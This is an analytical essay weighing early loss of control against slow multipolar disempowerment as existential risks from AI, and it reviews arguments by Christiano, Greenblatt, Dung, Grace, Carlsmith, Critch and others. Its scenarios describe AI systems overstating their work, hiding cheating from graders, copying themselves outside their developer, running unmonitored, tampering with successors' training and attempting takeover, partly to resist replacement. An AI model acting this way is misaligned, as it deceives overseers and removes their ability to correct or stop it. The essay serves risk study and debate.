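# Early loss of control or slow multipolar decline: which is the larger existential risk from AI?

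## The two pathways and how they differ

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain a say over their own future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea that machines might cause such a catastrophe from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002, Bostrom warned that people might mistakenly give a superintelligent machine goals that lead it to destroy humanity.

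Researchers who take existential risk from AI seriously disagree about how it would unfold. Some expect early loss of control, in which people lose the ability to correct or stop one of the first very capable AI systems within a short period. Others put at least as much weight on multipolar decline, in which many competing actors hand over work and decisions to AI until humanity as a whole no longer controls its future. A multipolar world has several powerful actors, none able to dominate the rest.

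Both sides also use four other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. An AI is aligned if it does what its developer or user wants and approves of. Oversight is people's ability, with or without AI help, to see what an AI system is doing, judge it and stop it. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that starts when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

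Early loss of control might begin when a company sets its newest model to work on designing the next one. Within months the model does most of the research, faster than the staff can read it. Its training rewarded behaviour that looked good to the graders and left it with goals that nobody intended. It behaves well in every test, because the company retrains any model that fails. Then it builds a successor with the same goals and copies itself to computers outside the company, so that by the time an engineer notices, nobody can switch it off.

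*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and others, gives a longer account of this kind. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, describes it as a rapid path to superintelligence, sped up by rivalry between the United States and China, that could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. The phrase "loss of control" is also used more broadly. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an official account in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, perhaps after they become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. That account does not specify how many systems are involved or how long the process takes.

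To illustrate multipolar decline, suppose developers keep their AI systems obedient. A shipping firm hands route planning to AI, then purchasing, then hiring, because a competitor did so and cut its prices. Banks, ministries and armies do the same, each for reasons that look sound at the time. One country legally requires firms to keep human managers, and its exports collapse. Thirty years later, people still vote and own shares, but automated firms pay most of the taxes, automated forces keep order, and AI drafts laws too complicated for any legislator to understand. When a majority of voters decides that something has gone wrong, their votes change very little.

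*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, named one version of this story. It claims that human influence could erode without any single transformative advance in AI. As machines displace human labour and thought, people would lose both their formal control over institutions and the informal influence they had because those institutions could not run without them.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

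Writers often call the slow pathway a whimper and the fast one a bang. The terms entered this debate through alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like*, which borrowed them from T. S. Eliot. Christiano's bang differs from the takeover that people now tend to mean by the word. He thinks failure probably won't match the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he describes the failure he expects in two parts.

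Part I, the whimper, rests on the difference between goals that people can measure over short periods and goals that they cannot. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he ought to vote for Alice is harder to improve this way, because no quick score shows whether the help did any good. Machine learning improves systems by large-scale trial and error, so it favours measurable tasks. Companies, police forces and legislatures would use it to pursue proxies such as profit or low reported crime. At first, improving the proxy also serves its purpose. Later, suppressing complaints becomes an easier way to lower reported crime than preventing crimes. People notice and fix the measures until this becomes too complicated for them, and systems that also learn by trial and error take over the work.

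Christiano doubts that people would agree on a moment when this world went wrong. Many people would be getting richer. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, and well-informed observers would disagree in good faith about whether things were going badly.

Part II concerns patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or learned ways of acting, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because systems that perform well are used more widely. Developers who try to screen out such policies by favouring systems that seem straightforward end up rewarding the appearance of straightforwardness. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which suggests that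 the problem is common. But training changes working policies gradually, so developers might obtain systems that roughly do the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still finds it very plausible that the behaviour would arise by default.

The sudden loss of control, or "bang", comes once society depends so heavily on AI systems that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few of them to fail, which worsens the shock and pushes more systems into conditions their training never covered. Systems that had behaved well in order to gain influence now have more to gain by seizing it. People then face many powerful systems that they cannot remove. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it.

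So the sudden loss of control (the "bang") happens in a world already full of AI systems, and it develops out of the gradual decline (the "whimper"). No single AI has to seize power. Christiano accepts that very fast progress would bring events closer to the familiar picture of an AI takeover, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory.

Both parts also assume that developers have failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The post therefore offers little reason to expect decline in a world where AI is obedient, as in the shipping firm example above. People who cite the post in support of multipolar decline sometimes overlook this. The post also doesn't assign probabilities to its two stories, and Christiano warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

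### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, states the contrast more formally, as two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis says the risk from superintelligent AI comes from "abrupt large-scale events" that end humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential. Kasirzadeh attributes this view to the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses the term "existential catastrophe" only for a single decisive event, not for a series of events that are bad in total. The accumulative hypothesis says smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

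The two pathways differ in causal structure as well as pace. In the decisive case, a single superintelligence causes the disruption and reaches nearly every important system through the networks that connect them. Each gain makes the next one easier, since more computing power lets it find better strategies for acquiring still more. In the accumulative case, many AI systems cause local disruptions that spread along particular routes, and damage from separate sources combines until society can no longer correct itself.

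A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates this. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and criminals can enter critical networks through household devices. None of these problems is existential by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

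Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains why a collapse would reach everywhere, but not why it would be permanent, which the hypothesis also requires. The pandemic was a global shock from which economies recovered.

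The accumulative hypothesis also differs from gradual disempowerment, although writers tend to group them together. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both, treats them as two scenarios of one type. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in a visible breakdown after a trigger, whereas the erosion that Kulveit and co-authors describe can run to completion while basic services keep working and the economy grows.

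### Four features that come apart

The popular contrast is between a fast takeover by one misaligned AI, against everyone's will, and a slow decline that involves many actors and that people more or less accept. This contrast combines four separate features: speed, the number of actors, whether the AI systems are misaligned, and whether some people consent. Even careful classifications tend to vary several of these at once. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares sudden and gradual loss of control on seven dimensions. Although the labels refer only to speed, sudden loss also involves a single AI and a linear chain of causes, while gradual loss involves many agents and non-linear causes, such as feedback between systems.

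Speed is ambiguous because a slow build-up can end quickly. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American stocks before the market rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Traders had spent years automating that market. The rebound makes the episode a poor guide to irreversible harm, but it shows how a sudden multipolar collapse could result from a long and unremarkable change.

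The opposite mixture is a slow takeover by one system. For example, a misaligned AI might manage a firm's investments well for fifteen years, making its owners rich while it buys computing hardware and improves itself, and move against them only when no coalition could resist. This scenario is as slow as multipolar decline, but its cause is the same as in loss of control. Sorting scenarios by speed alone can therefore lead to the wrong remedy, such as a treaty to slow competition among firms, which might do nothing about this system if nobody detects what it is aiming at.

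Misalignment also varies independently. Both halves of Christiano's story require misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI having overtly hostile goals, and Kasirzadeh's scenario combines malfunctions with deliberate misuse by people. The narrow meaning of "aligned" matters here, because a system that faithfully serves its owner is aligned in that sense even if the owner cares nothing for the rest of humanity.

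People can consent to the slow pathway to different degrees. The owner of the shipping firm agrees to automate purchasing, but not to any particular future for humanity. Andrew Critch's 2024 post *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* describes a stronger form of consent. It compares the two risks and calls the slow one "multipolar, gradual, and effectively consensual" for a small fraction of people. If those people exist and hold power, warnings will not change their minds, because they already accept where the process leads.

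### The point of no return

A catastrophe can become unavoidable years before its effects are complete. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that forecasts should aim at the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risk can do little about it.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's test environment, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who do not believe in the danger are about to build and release their own. Conquest might take years from there, but the outcome is settled. In another example, AI is weaker but earns so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown while safety research falls behind. In a third, AI can do little well except persuade, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take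 the risk seriously. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's similar point that what matters is the time when action is still possible, as with climate change, where the damage arrives long after the emissions.

"Near-term" for early loss of control and "medium-term" for multipolar decline should be read as dates for the point of no return. A forecast of loss of control by 2030 means that some system will have permanently escaped correction by then. Ordinary life could go on through 2031, and any deaths could come later still. Critch likewise gives separate dates for when humanity's fate is sealed and when the last deaths occur.

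The idea of a single day after which it is too late to change course fits multipolar decline less well, because the chance of changing course may instead fall from good to negligible over a stretch of years. Kokotajlo grants that influence over the future may be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. The stretch could start early, since two of his three examples involve AI well short of AGI. A decline that becomes obvious only in the 2050s might therefore become irreversible in the same years in which an early loss of control would occur.

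## The case that early loss of control is the larger risk

People who rank early loss of control first expect the first AI systems able to do AI research to determine humanity's future before a slow decline could. Some are much more confident than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute regard losing control as the default result of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an overview of their book. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks careful companies might keep control but doubts that they will be careful enough. He explained his argument in an interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, disputed most of the steps.

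### From automated research to takeover

The argument begins with companies handing AI research to AI. Greenblatt expects AI to become good at this work early because much of it is easy to check. A company can give a model eight chips, ask it to train a small language model to a fixed standard, and reward it for speed. Partial success is visible, which is often not true in mathematics, and most improvements add to one another. Once AI matches the best human researchers, an intelligence explosion could follow, and Greenblatt's median guess is that four or five years of progress would then happen in one. Patel objected that practice on small tasks may not produce new ways of thinking about a problem. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is shallower than mathematics and depends more on detailed intuition about experiments than on deep theory.

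Work that is hard to check speeds up less, and much AI safety work is hard to check. Unintended goals also become a problem in this kind of work. The systems in Greenblatt's story are at first sloppy rather than malicious, and they overstate what they have done, because training rewarded this behavior. Greenblatt claims in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) that current systems already behave this way on difficult tasks. An AI company employee who has called current systems "pretty aligned" replied to the post without disputing its specific claims.

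Companies would then look for the cheating and train against it, which could teach a system either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught. Cheating that nobody notices continues to earn reward. If staff discover some of it months later and penalise that too, they favour systems that conceal their cheating for longer. Paul Christiano describes the same two possible outcomes in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* and says it is unclear to him which one training would produce.

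Patel thought the pessimistic branch needed more support. He noted that parents punish children for stealing biscuits, and most children come to accept the rule rather than waiting years for a chance to rob their parents. Greenblatt pointed out that children start with social instincts and that AI goes through far more training on outcomes, which gives it many more chances to learn a specific way of cheating. Patel replied that developers also apply far more pressure towards good behaviour than any parent could, since they can test millions of copies in contrived situations and adjust the system directly. Greenblatt conceded that nobody knows how these pressures balance. His remaining evidence was that AI systems mislead him about their work more than his colleagues do. That is a reason to worry about current training, but it doesn't show what better training would produce.

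Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident about this step. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compared AI training to human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but it led people to eat Oreos and Doritos once they could make them. The small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them widened as their technology improved. The analogy shows how a goal that looks right in one environment can have bad results in another. It is weaker as a forecast because AI developers can try to inspect a model's motives and test its behavior in advance, while evolution involved no such checks.

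Even badly motivated systems would be manageable if people could recognise them. At present, developers notice bad behaviour, trace it to its cause in training and correct it. Greenblatt expects this routine to fail as AI systems come to recognise tests, build the training tasks for their successors and store notes in forms that people cannot read. A company could have one AI report on another, but staff might dismiss a report if they investigated and found nothing they could understand. They would also struggle to train a good informer, since they would not know what it should report.

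Patel asked whether any evidence could count against this view, if good behaviour in tests might only mean better concealment. Greenblatt said that improving scores are good news. He had predicted that cheating would become rarer while the worst cases became more serious, so he was surprised when it recently became more common. But he also thinks basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI have worked better than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

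Yudkowsky and Soares stress that developers may get only one attempt. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book compares the problem to space missions. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and a lander may crash if it meets something they failed to anticipate. Similarly, nobody can safely test how an AI behaves once it really could take over.

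The last step is takeover, but a system that wants a high score has no obvious reason to seize power. Patel imagined an AI told to design the next great iPhone. It could break into its developer's servers, record a perfect score and stop. Greenblatt replied that the developer would secure the servers and train against that trick, which might leave systems with longer plans or broader aims. One such system might actually want to make the phones and be willing to seize whatever helped. If takeover became easy enough, even a system with modest goals might prefer it, because control would leave it with more options.

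By that stage AI would be doing most of the company's work. Greenblatt has described, in general terms, how misaligned systems could use this position. They might run unmonitored on the company's computers, operate copies elsewhere, and tamper with the training of their successors. Later they might gain control of industry or a military advantage. The tampering would most directly threaten people's ability to recover, because building a new model would no longer fix the misalignment if each model inherited the goals of the last.

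Patel doubted that this could lead to global takeover. Widespread cheating sounded to him more like a series of flash crashes, and he saw no reason why systems from rival companies would join one conspiracy. Greenblatt answered that models have common ancestry. He said Google DeepMind once found that its models kept producing text that lamented their own failures. The cause was the data it used to start them off, and the trait persisted after staff filtered out every example that looked like it. This example is better evidence for a joint failure within one firm than across rivals.

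In his talk, Christiano describes a joint failure that he considers the most likely route to catastrophe. It happens after AI has spread through the economy, like the "bang" in his 2019 post. By then AI also does most of the monitoring of other AI, so people depend on the monitors not sharing the faults of the systems they monitor. This takeover would come later and involve more AI systems than one that begins in a single laboratory. Whether it counts as early depends on how quickly firms and governments deploy the first capable systems.

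Governments might also act before that point. Patel suggested that if an AI killed a thousand people to raise quarterly profits, development would halt until someone solved the problem. Greenblatt thought a halt was possible, but he could also imagine the United States and China deciding that their rivalry left no time for one, or companies removing the visible signs of the problem and believing they had fixed it. In a 2024 exchange under Critch's post, Kokotajlo also doubted that fear would prevent an intelligence explosion, because the heads of the major AI companies were eager to start one. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute had been even more pessimistic. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, one of its co-founders wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

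### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung has put the case in a form that needs few of these details. He argues from four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI by 2100, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, at least one system with that capability will be misaligned.
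4. If such a misaligned system exists, at least one will try to disempower humanity.

The conclusion is that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung adds a fifth premise, that an AI capable of this will succeed if it tries. This is nearly true by definition, because he calls an AI capable of something only if it would succeed on trying. He counts extinction as a form of permanent disempowerment and considers it the most likely one.

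Dung supports the first premise mainly with the steady gains that developers have made by training larger models on more data. Superiority in a few areas that confer power, such as science or military strategy, might be enough for his argument, so it does not require an intelligence explosion or AI that exceeds people at everything. He bases the second premise on commercial and military incentives, and on the tendency of computing power to become cheaper and ideas to spread. Many firms and states could therefore eventually build such a system, and some of them would underestimate the danger.

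The third premise rests on the difficulty of specifying what developers want and of ensuring that the system still pursues it in situations unlike its training. Every developer must manage both with each sufficiently powerful system, and a failure may leave no chance to try again. Dung supports the fourth premise with an idea Christiano also uses, instrumental convergence, which holds that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. For example, a system whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them if nobody could switch it off.

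Because the argument is logically valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all four premises being true together. That minimum is the probability of the first premise multiplied by the probability of each later premise, given the ones before it. For illustration, if each of these four probabilities were 80 percent, the minimum would be about 41 percent. If the last were only 30 percent, the minimum would fall to about 15 percent.

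The fourth premise matters most, because a system can be misaligned without being dangerous. An AI that exaggerates its progress on a coding task is misaligned, but something further would have to lead it to try to overpower everyone. Dung admits that the inference would be weaker if an AI's motives were a mixture of competing drives, as people's are. He replies that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward, seems to produce a single final goal that the system's other goals serve. Greenblatt's account of current models fits this poorly, since he finds that they pursue reward strongly in some contexts and hardly at all in others.

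Dung's argument also leaves open whether a takeover would come early, though it supports takeover by misaligned AI over decline under obedient AI. A misaligned system that seized power in 2080, after decades of competition among many developers, would satisfy every premise. The number of developers even supports two of the premises.

### Must a capable AI try to take over?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions the link between having goals and seeking control. She starts from the utility maximiser, an agent that always takes the action that best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. Almost any resource is useful to such an agent. A maximiser that wanted everything to be red and another that wanted everything to be cubes could in principle both succeed, but they would still compete for energy.

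No physical system can calculate well enough to be a perfect maximiser, however, and many useful systems may not come close. Grace describes a range from an ordinary thermostat to a device that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. An AI that had learned to behave like a good retail manager might run Walmart for profit, make plans and forecast the market, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains. Buyers might well prefer such an AI, just as employers often choose people who follow the rules over people who pursue the firm's success unpredictably.

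Part of this argument is now weaker. Grace thought that demand might remain mostly for systems that transform an input into an output, such as the image generator DALL-E. But on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt described companies that reward models for results on long tasks, and he expects them to organise AI into teams with large objectives. Both practices push towards persistent pursuit of a goal. Grace's more general objection still holds. Commercial pressure is limited in how goal-directed it makes AI systems, and a disaster would require a certain degree of goal-directedness. Without an estimate of either, we can't conclude that ordinary commercial development would make AI goal-directed enough to cause a disaster.

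Grace also doubts that slightly wrong values must be disastrous. People's values differ, and an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for most of us than letting other people decide. Machine learning already produces convincing human faces, and perhaps it can learn values about as accurately. The comparison works best when people can spot the errors, as they can with a face that has no nose, but Greenblatt is worried about work that people cannot judge. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and feigns good values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

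Joe Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for risk from power-seeking AI tend to assume that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. He admits that his own earlier report on the risk partly shared this assumption. Without it, he argues, a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it could plan and carry out the attempt and cared about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with five minutes to fetch a coffee, for example, would gain nothing from a takeover that took a month. The AI would also have to prefer the gamble to the best peaceful alternative.

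Whether an AI would gain by attempting a takeover depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued ordinary work at 0.6. It gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds 60 percent, so at even odds it would keep working. If success were almost certain, an AI would gain by trying even if it valued a successful takeover only slightly more than ordinary work.

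The number of ways an AI could take control also matters. If they all involve deceiving people, a strong aversion to deception might stop all of them, even if developers had instilled it imperfectly. If there are hundreds of different ways, the AI is more likely to find one that its aversions do not cover. One critic of Dung argues that states and firms with conflicting interests usually trade because fighting is costly for both sides. But a bargain between people and AI would need guarantees, and people would have trouble trusting a partner that expected to be much stronger in a year.

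Greenblatt's views suggest two replies to Carlsmith. He thinks that AI systems no more intelligent than people, but faster and very well coordinated, might in principle be able to take over. He also thinks they might try early, with a lower chance of success, if they expected their developer to replace them with models that had different preferences. For such a system, ordinary work might be worth much less than 0.6.

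Carlsmith accepts that extremely powerful AI might have easy ways to take control. He is hopeful about the period before that, when weaker systems could help people with alignment research, security and coordination. He is also more optimistic about preventing any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage than about preventing several AIs with different values from taking over together. Greenblatt worries that even honest and capable AIs doing this research might fall behind. They could report that they were unable to align the next generation in time and needed people to slow development down. Better alignment would not ensure that people listened, because that is a political matter.

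### How much the early risk leaves for slow decline

So far the argument is that early loss of control could happen. Showing that it is the larger risk requires comparing it with slow decline, and the simplest comparison is based on which would come first. Humanity has to survive its first very capable AI systems before it can lose control slowly to later ones. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accordingly calls slow decline a "Phase 2" problem. Any future that ends in early loss of control cannot also end in slow decline.

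Slow decline can only happen in futures that survive the early risk. If early loss of control has probability *e*, and slow decline has probability *d* among the surviving futures, then the total probability of slow decline is (1 − *e*) × *d*. If *e* were one in three, slow decline would have to occur in more than half of the surviving futures to be the larger risk. If *e* were one half or more, slow decline could never be larger. But if *e* were one in twenty, a *d* just above 5 percent would be enough. The order of the two risks therefore strengthens the case for the early one a great deal if *e* is already high, but very little if it is low.

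The argument also depends on the two pathways happening one after the other. But their points of no return may fall in the same years, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that "gradual" may still mean fairly few years. If so, it would be arbitrary to attribute each bad future to early loss of control before considering slow decline.

A commenter on Critch's post offered a second argument. Critch fears what he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which firms automate enough industries to sustain an economy with no people in it, and that economy then destroys the conditions people need to live. The commenter replied that the technology this requires would also allow much quicker ways to kill everyone, which would be very hard to defend against. Even if developers had nominally solved the problem of controlling AI, somebody's deliberate or accidental use of that technology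 would probably end humanity before the slow decline could.

Critch answered that he counts each future only once. If a loss of control leads to extinction through automated industry, he attributes the extinction to the loss of control, and he counts only the remaining cases as slow decline. He agreed with the commenter about any extinction completed within about ten years, but his slow cases take longer. Most become inevitable between 2030 and 2040, and the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

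That deals with double counting, but Critch does not explain in this reply why nobody would use the quicker technology during those ten or twenty years. Perhaps the people and AI systems in charge of it would not want to use it and would stop others from doing so. Governments have held large nuclear arsenals for decades without fighting a nuclear war, but that precedent becomes less reassuring as more actors gain access to the quicker technology.

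The redundancy argument supports the case for early loss of control less than it first appears to. In the commenter's scenario, people still control their AI, and the catastrophe comes from misuse or an accident. This makes slow decline less likely, but it doesn't make the takeover that Greenblatt or Yudkowsky and Soares describe more likely. The argument also applies only to extinction. People could permanently lose their influence over governments, armies and the economy even if nobody ever used the technology that could kill them.

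## The case that slow multipolar decline is the larger risk

Those who think slow decline is likely argue that less has to go wrong for it to happen than for an early loss of control. Firms and states need only keep competing once AI can do most of their work better and more cheaply than people. Progress on alignment would reduce the risk of an early loss of control, but it might increase the risk of slow decline, because people hand over more work to machines they trust.

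Critch ranks slow decline as the largest risk, while Kulveit and co-authors claim only that it is an existential risk in its own right. Critch's mechanism starts with companies that learn to operate without people, and theirs starts with institutions that have served people partly because they needed them.

### An economy that can run without people

Critch describes such an economy in an earlier post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies turn it into software for managers. The software analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without their involvement. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry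 automates its management.

The most automated firms then begin to trade mainly with one another. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, as well as new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. Critch calls this network the production web. One firm in the web adapts its management software to do engineering, including upgrading the software itself. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

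At first the public does well, because the web sells plentiful goods at very low prices. Regulators cannot work out how the firms produce so much, because the firms have abandoned human-managed banks for digital currencies and left no paper trail. Nobody can win a lawsuit against them, since competition law requires harm to consumers and consumers are getting bargains. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.

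In a 2024 post, Critch divides industries into two groups. The machine economy contains those needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains those that serve people and are of no use to machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. The machine economy could run without human customers because its industries could supply one another. A mine would sell ore to a manufacturer, the manufacturer would sell diggers to the mine, and both would buy power from a utility that bought its turbines from the manufacturer.

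This shows that the machine economy could physically sustain itself, but something would still have to direct it towards growth. In the production web, the firms' software does so, because its developers tuned it to raise production and nobody can determine its actual goals. The production web is therefore not a clean example of decline under obedient AI, and a critic could reasonably call it a misalignment story in which many systems each play a small part.

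Critch cares less about the culprits than about the pressure driving them. He retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. In the last version, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries relax their rules to attract business and grow rich, and the stricter ones follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, aligning one AI system or closing one company would not stop automation if a competitor took its place.

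Critch wrote all three stories and they all end the same way, so they do not establish that the process is robust. They show that several details could vary without changing the result, provided that competition remains strong enough throughout. Critch cites policy research that found historical races to the top as well as to the bottom, and competitive pressure that differed between industries. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely on price but must all meet safety rules. The production web would emerge only if competition overwhelmed such rules in most of the industries that matter and in most countries.

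### Successionism

If AI is obedient, somebody has to want an economy that leaves people out, or at least be willing to allow it. Critch's explanation in the 2024 post is successionism, meaning the acceptance of machines as a successor species while foreseeing that they will cause human extinction within our lifetimes. Most of the motives he lists do not involve hatred of humanity. Some people put their own goals, or their group's, above everyone else's survival, and others are fixated on a short-term aim. Critch has met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, in which technology transforms or replaces the human species, and people who regard AI systems as humanity's children. He also believes he has seen romantic attachment to AI lead people toward successionism. A few people think humanity deserves to be punished.

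These people could cooperate without having the same motive or revealing their own. A developer who thinks of AI as humanity's child and an investor who cares only about the next ten years might fund the same fully automated mine. Their AI would be aligned in the narrow sense that it did what they asked.

Critch thinks that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, but does not report how he chose them, what he asked, or how many gave which answer. People also say things about the distant future that they would never act on. His report is therefore good evidence that such developers exist but very poor evidence of how many there are. Critch gives the same range, 1 to 10 percent, for the share of all humans who will willingly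 tolerate the dehumanisation of the economy, but his conversations with developers give little support to a forecast about humanity as a whole.

A group this small would matter only if its power grew. Suppose that successionists own 5 percent of the world's productive capital and reinvest it in machines that grow by 30 percent a year, while everyone else's capital grows by 10 percent. The successionists would own half of all capital after about 18 years, or after about 28 years if they started with 1 percent. These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends on a large and lasting advantage for those who neglect human needs. It also depends on the other 95 percent not taxing, restricting or expropriating the successionists during those years, even though they would begin with nearly all the wealth and enough votes to do so.

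Competition could be part of the reason the majority holds back, since a country that restricted its fastest-growing firms would fall behind its rivals. The arguments about successionism and the production web therefore support each other. Obedient AI might not protect people, because it would also obey successionists, and competition might keep the majority from stopping them.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

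*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and co-authors, argues that human extinction could happen without anyone wanting or accepting it. In its account, institutions in the economy, the state and culture drift away from human needs as they stop depending on people to do their work.

In the economy, people have influence both as workers and as consumers. Employers need workers, so they have to offer pay and conditions that workers will accept, and firms make what workers will buy with their wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, often ones that required more thought. AI could compete for those tasks as well. People could not influence a company by striking if it employed no workers. If wages fell as a share of income, spending would shift towards the owners of capital and towards automated firms buying from one another, and firms would produce more for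 those buyers.

States also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out orders as officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies and used automated police would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered or approved of it. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because rulers who can live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. But those rulers still need human soldiers, and many spend heavily to keep their citizens content.

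Armed forces may be under the most pressure to automate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of gradual disempowerment to them. In an arms race, refusing to adopt a superior AI system can look irresponsible, so each country gives its systems more authority. Operations then become too opaque and complex for people to supervise meaningfully. AI systems also replace soldiers who might have disobeyed orders.

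Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas, customs and stories have always depended on people to remember them and pass them on. This limits how harmful they can be, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. Destructive ideologies have shown that this limit is loose, and it would become looser if AI systems wrote most of the stories, chose who saw them and discussed them with one another. An idea could then spread because it suited those systems or held people's attention, whether or not it helped anyone live well. AI companions could also become a person's main source of conversation, and so of opinions.

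Any one of these losses might be manageable if the other two systems still worked. Voters can regulate companies, workers can bring down governments, and the public can shame both. Kulveit and co-authors think that AI could weaken all of these checks at the same time and that each loss would speed up the others. For example, a country might try to tax automated firms to support people who have lost their jobs. If the firms provided most of the government's revenue, they could threaten to leave. If they also owned the AI systems through which most voters follow the news, those systems could present the tax as a danger to prosperity, and voters might reject it. Without the money, people would have less time and fewer means to organise the next campaign, while the firms would have more to spend on opposing it.

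The argument is strongest where influence depends on being needed, as a striking worker's does, and weaker where influence has other sources. Retired people in rich democracies produce little for the market, yet governments spend a great deal on them. They have votes, and children and grandchildren who expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and co-authors could answer that pensioners live in a society that other people still run, and that nobody has seen what happens to legal rights when a whole population stops being useful. That is a fair answer, but it leaves the central claim without a close historical test. *Why do we need social singularity?* also objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

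The feedback could also run the other way. A government that taxed automation early could pay people enough to keep them influential as consumers and donors, and they would then vote to keep the tax. Kulveit and co-authors have shown how a decline could reinforce itself once well under way. Whether it gets that far depends on what people do in the early years, when they still have most of their influence.

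### From lost influence to permanent disempowerment

A decline in human influence becomes an existential catastrophe only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and they ask for a separate argument for each. Delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. For example, a finance ministry that lets AI draft its budget can still reject the draft, replace the system or go back to using officials.

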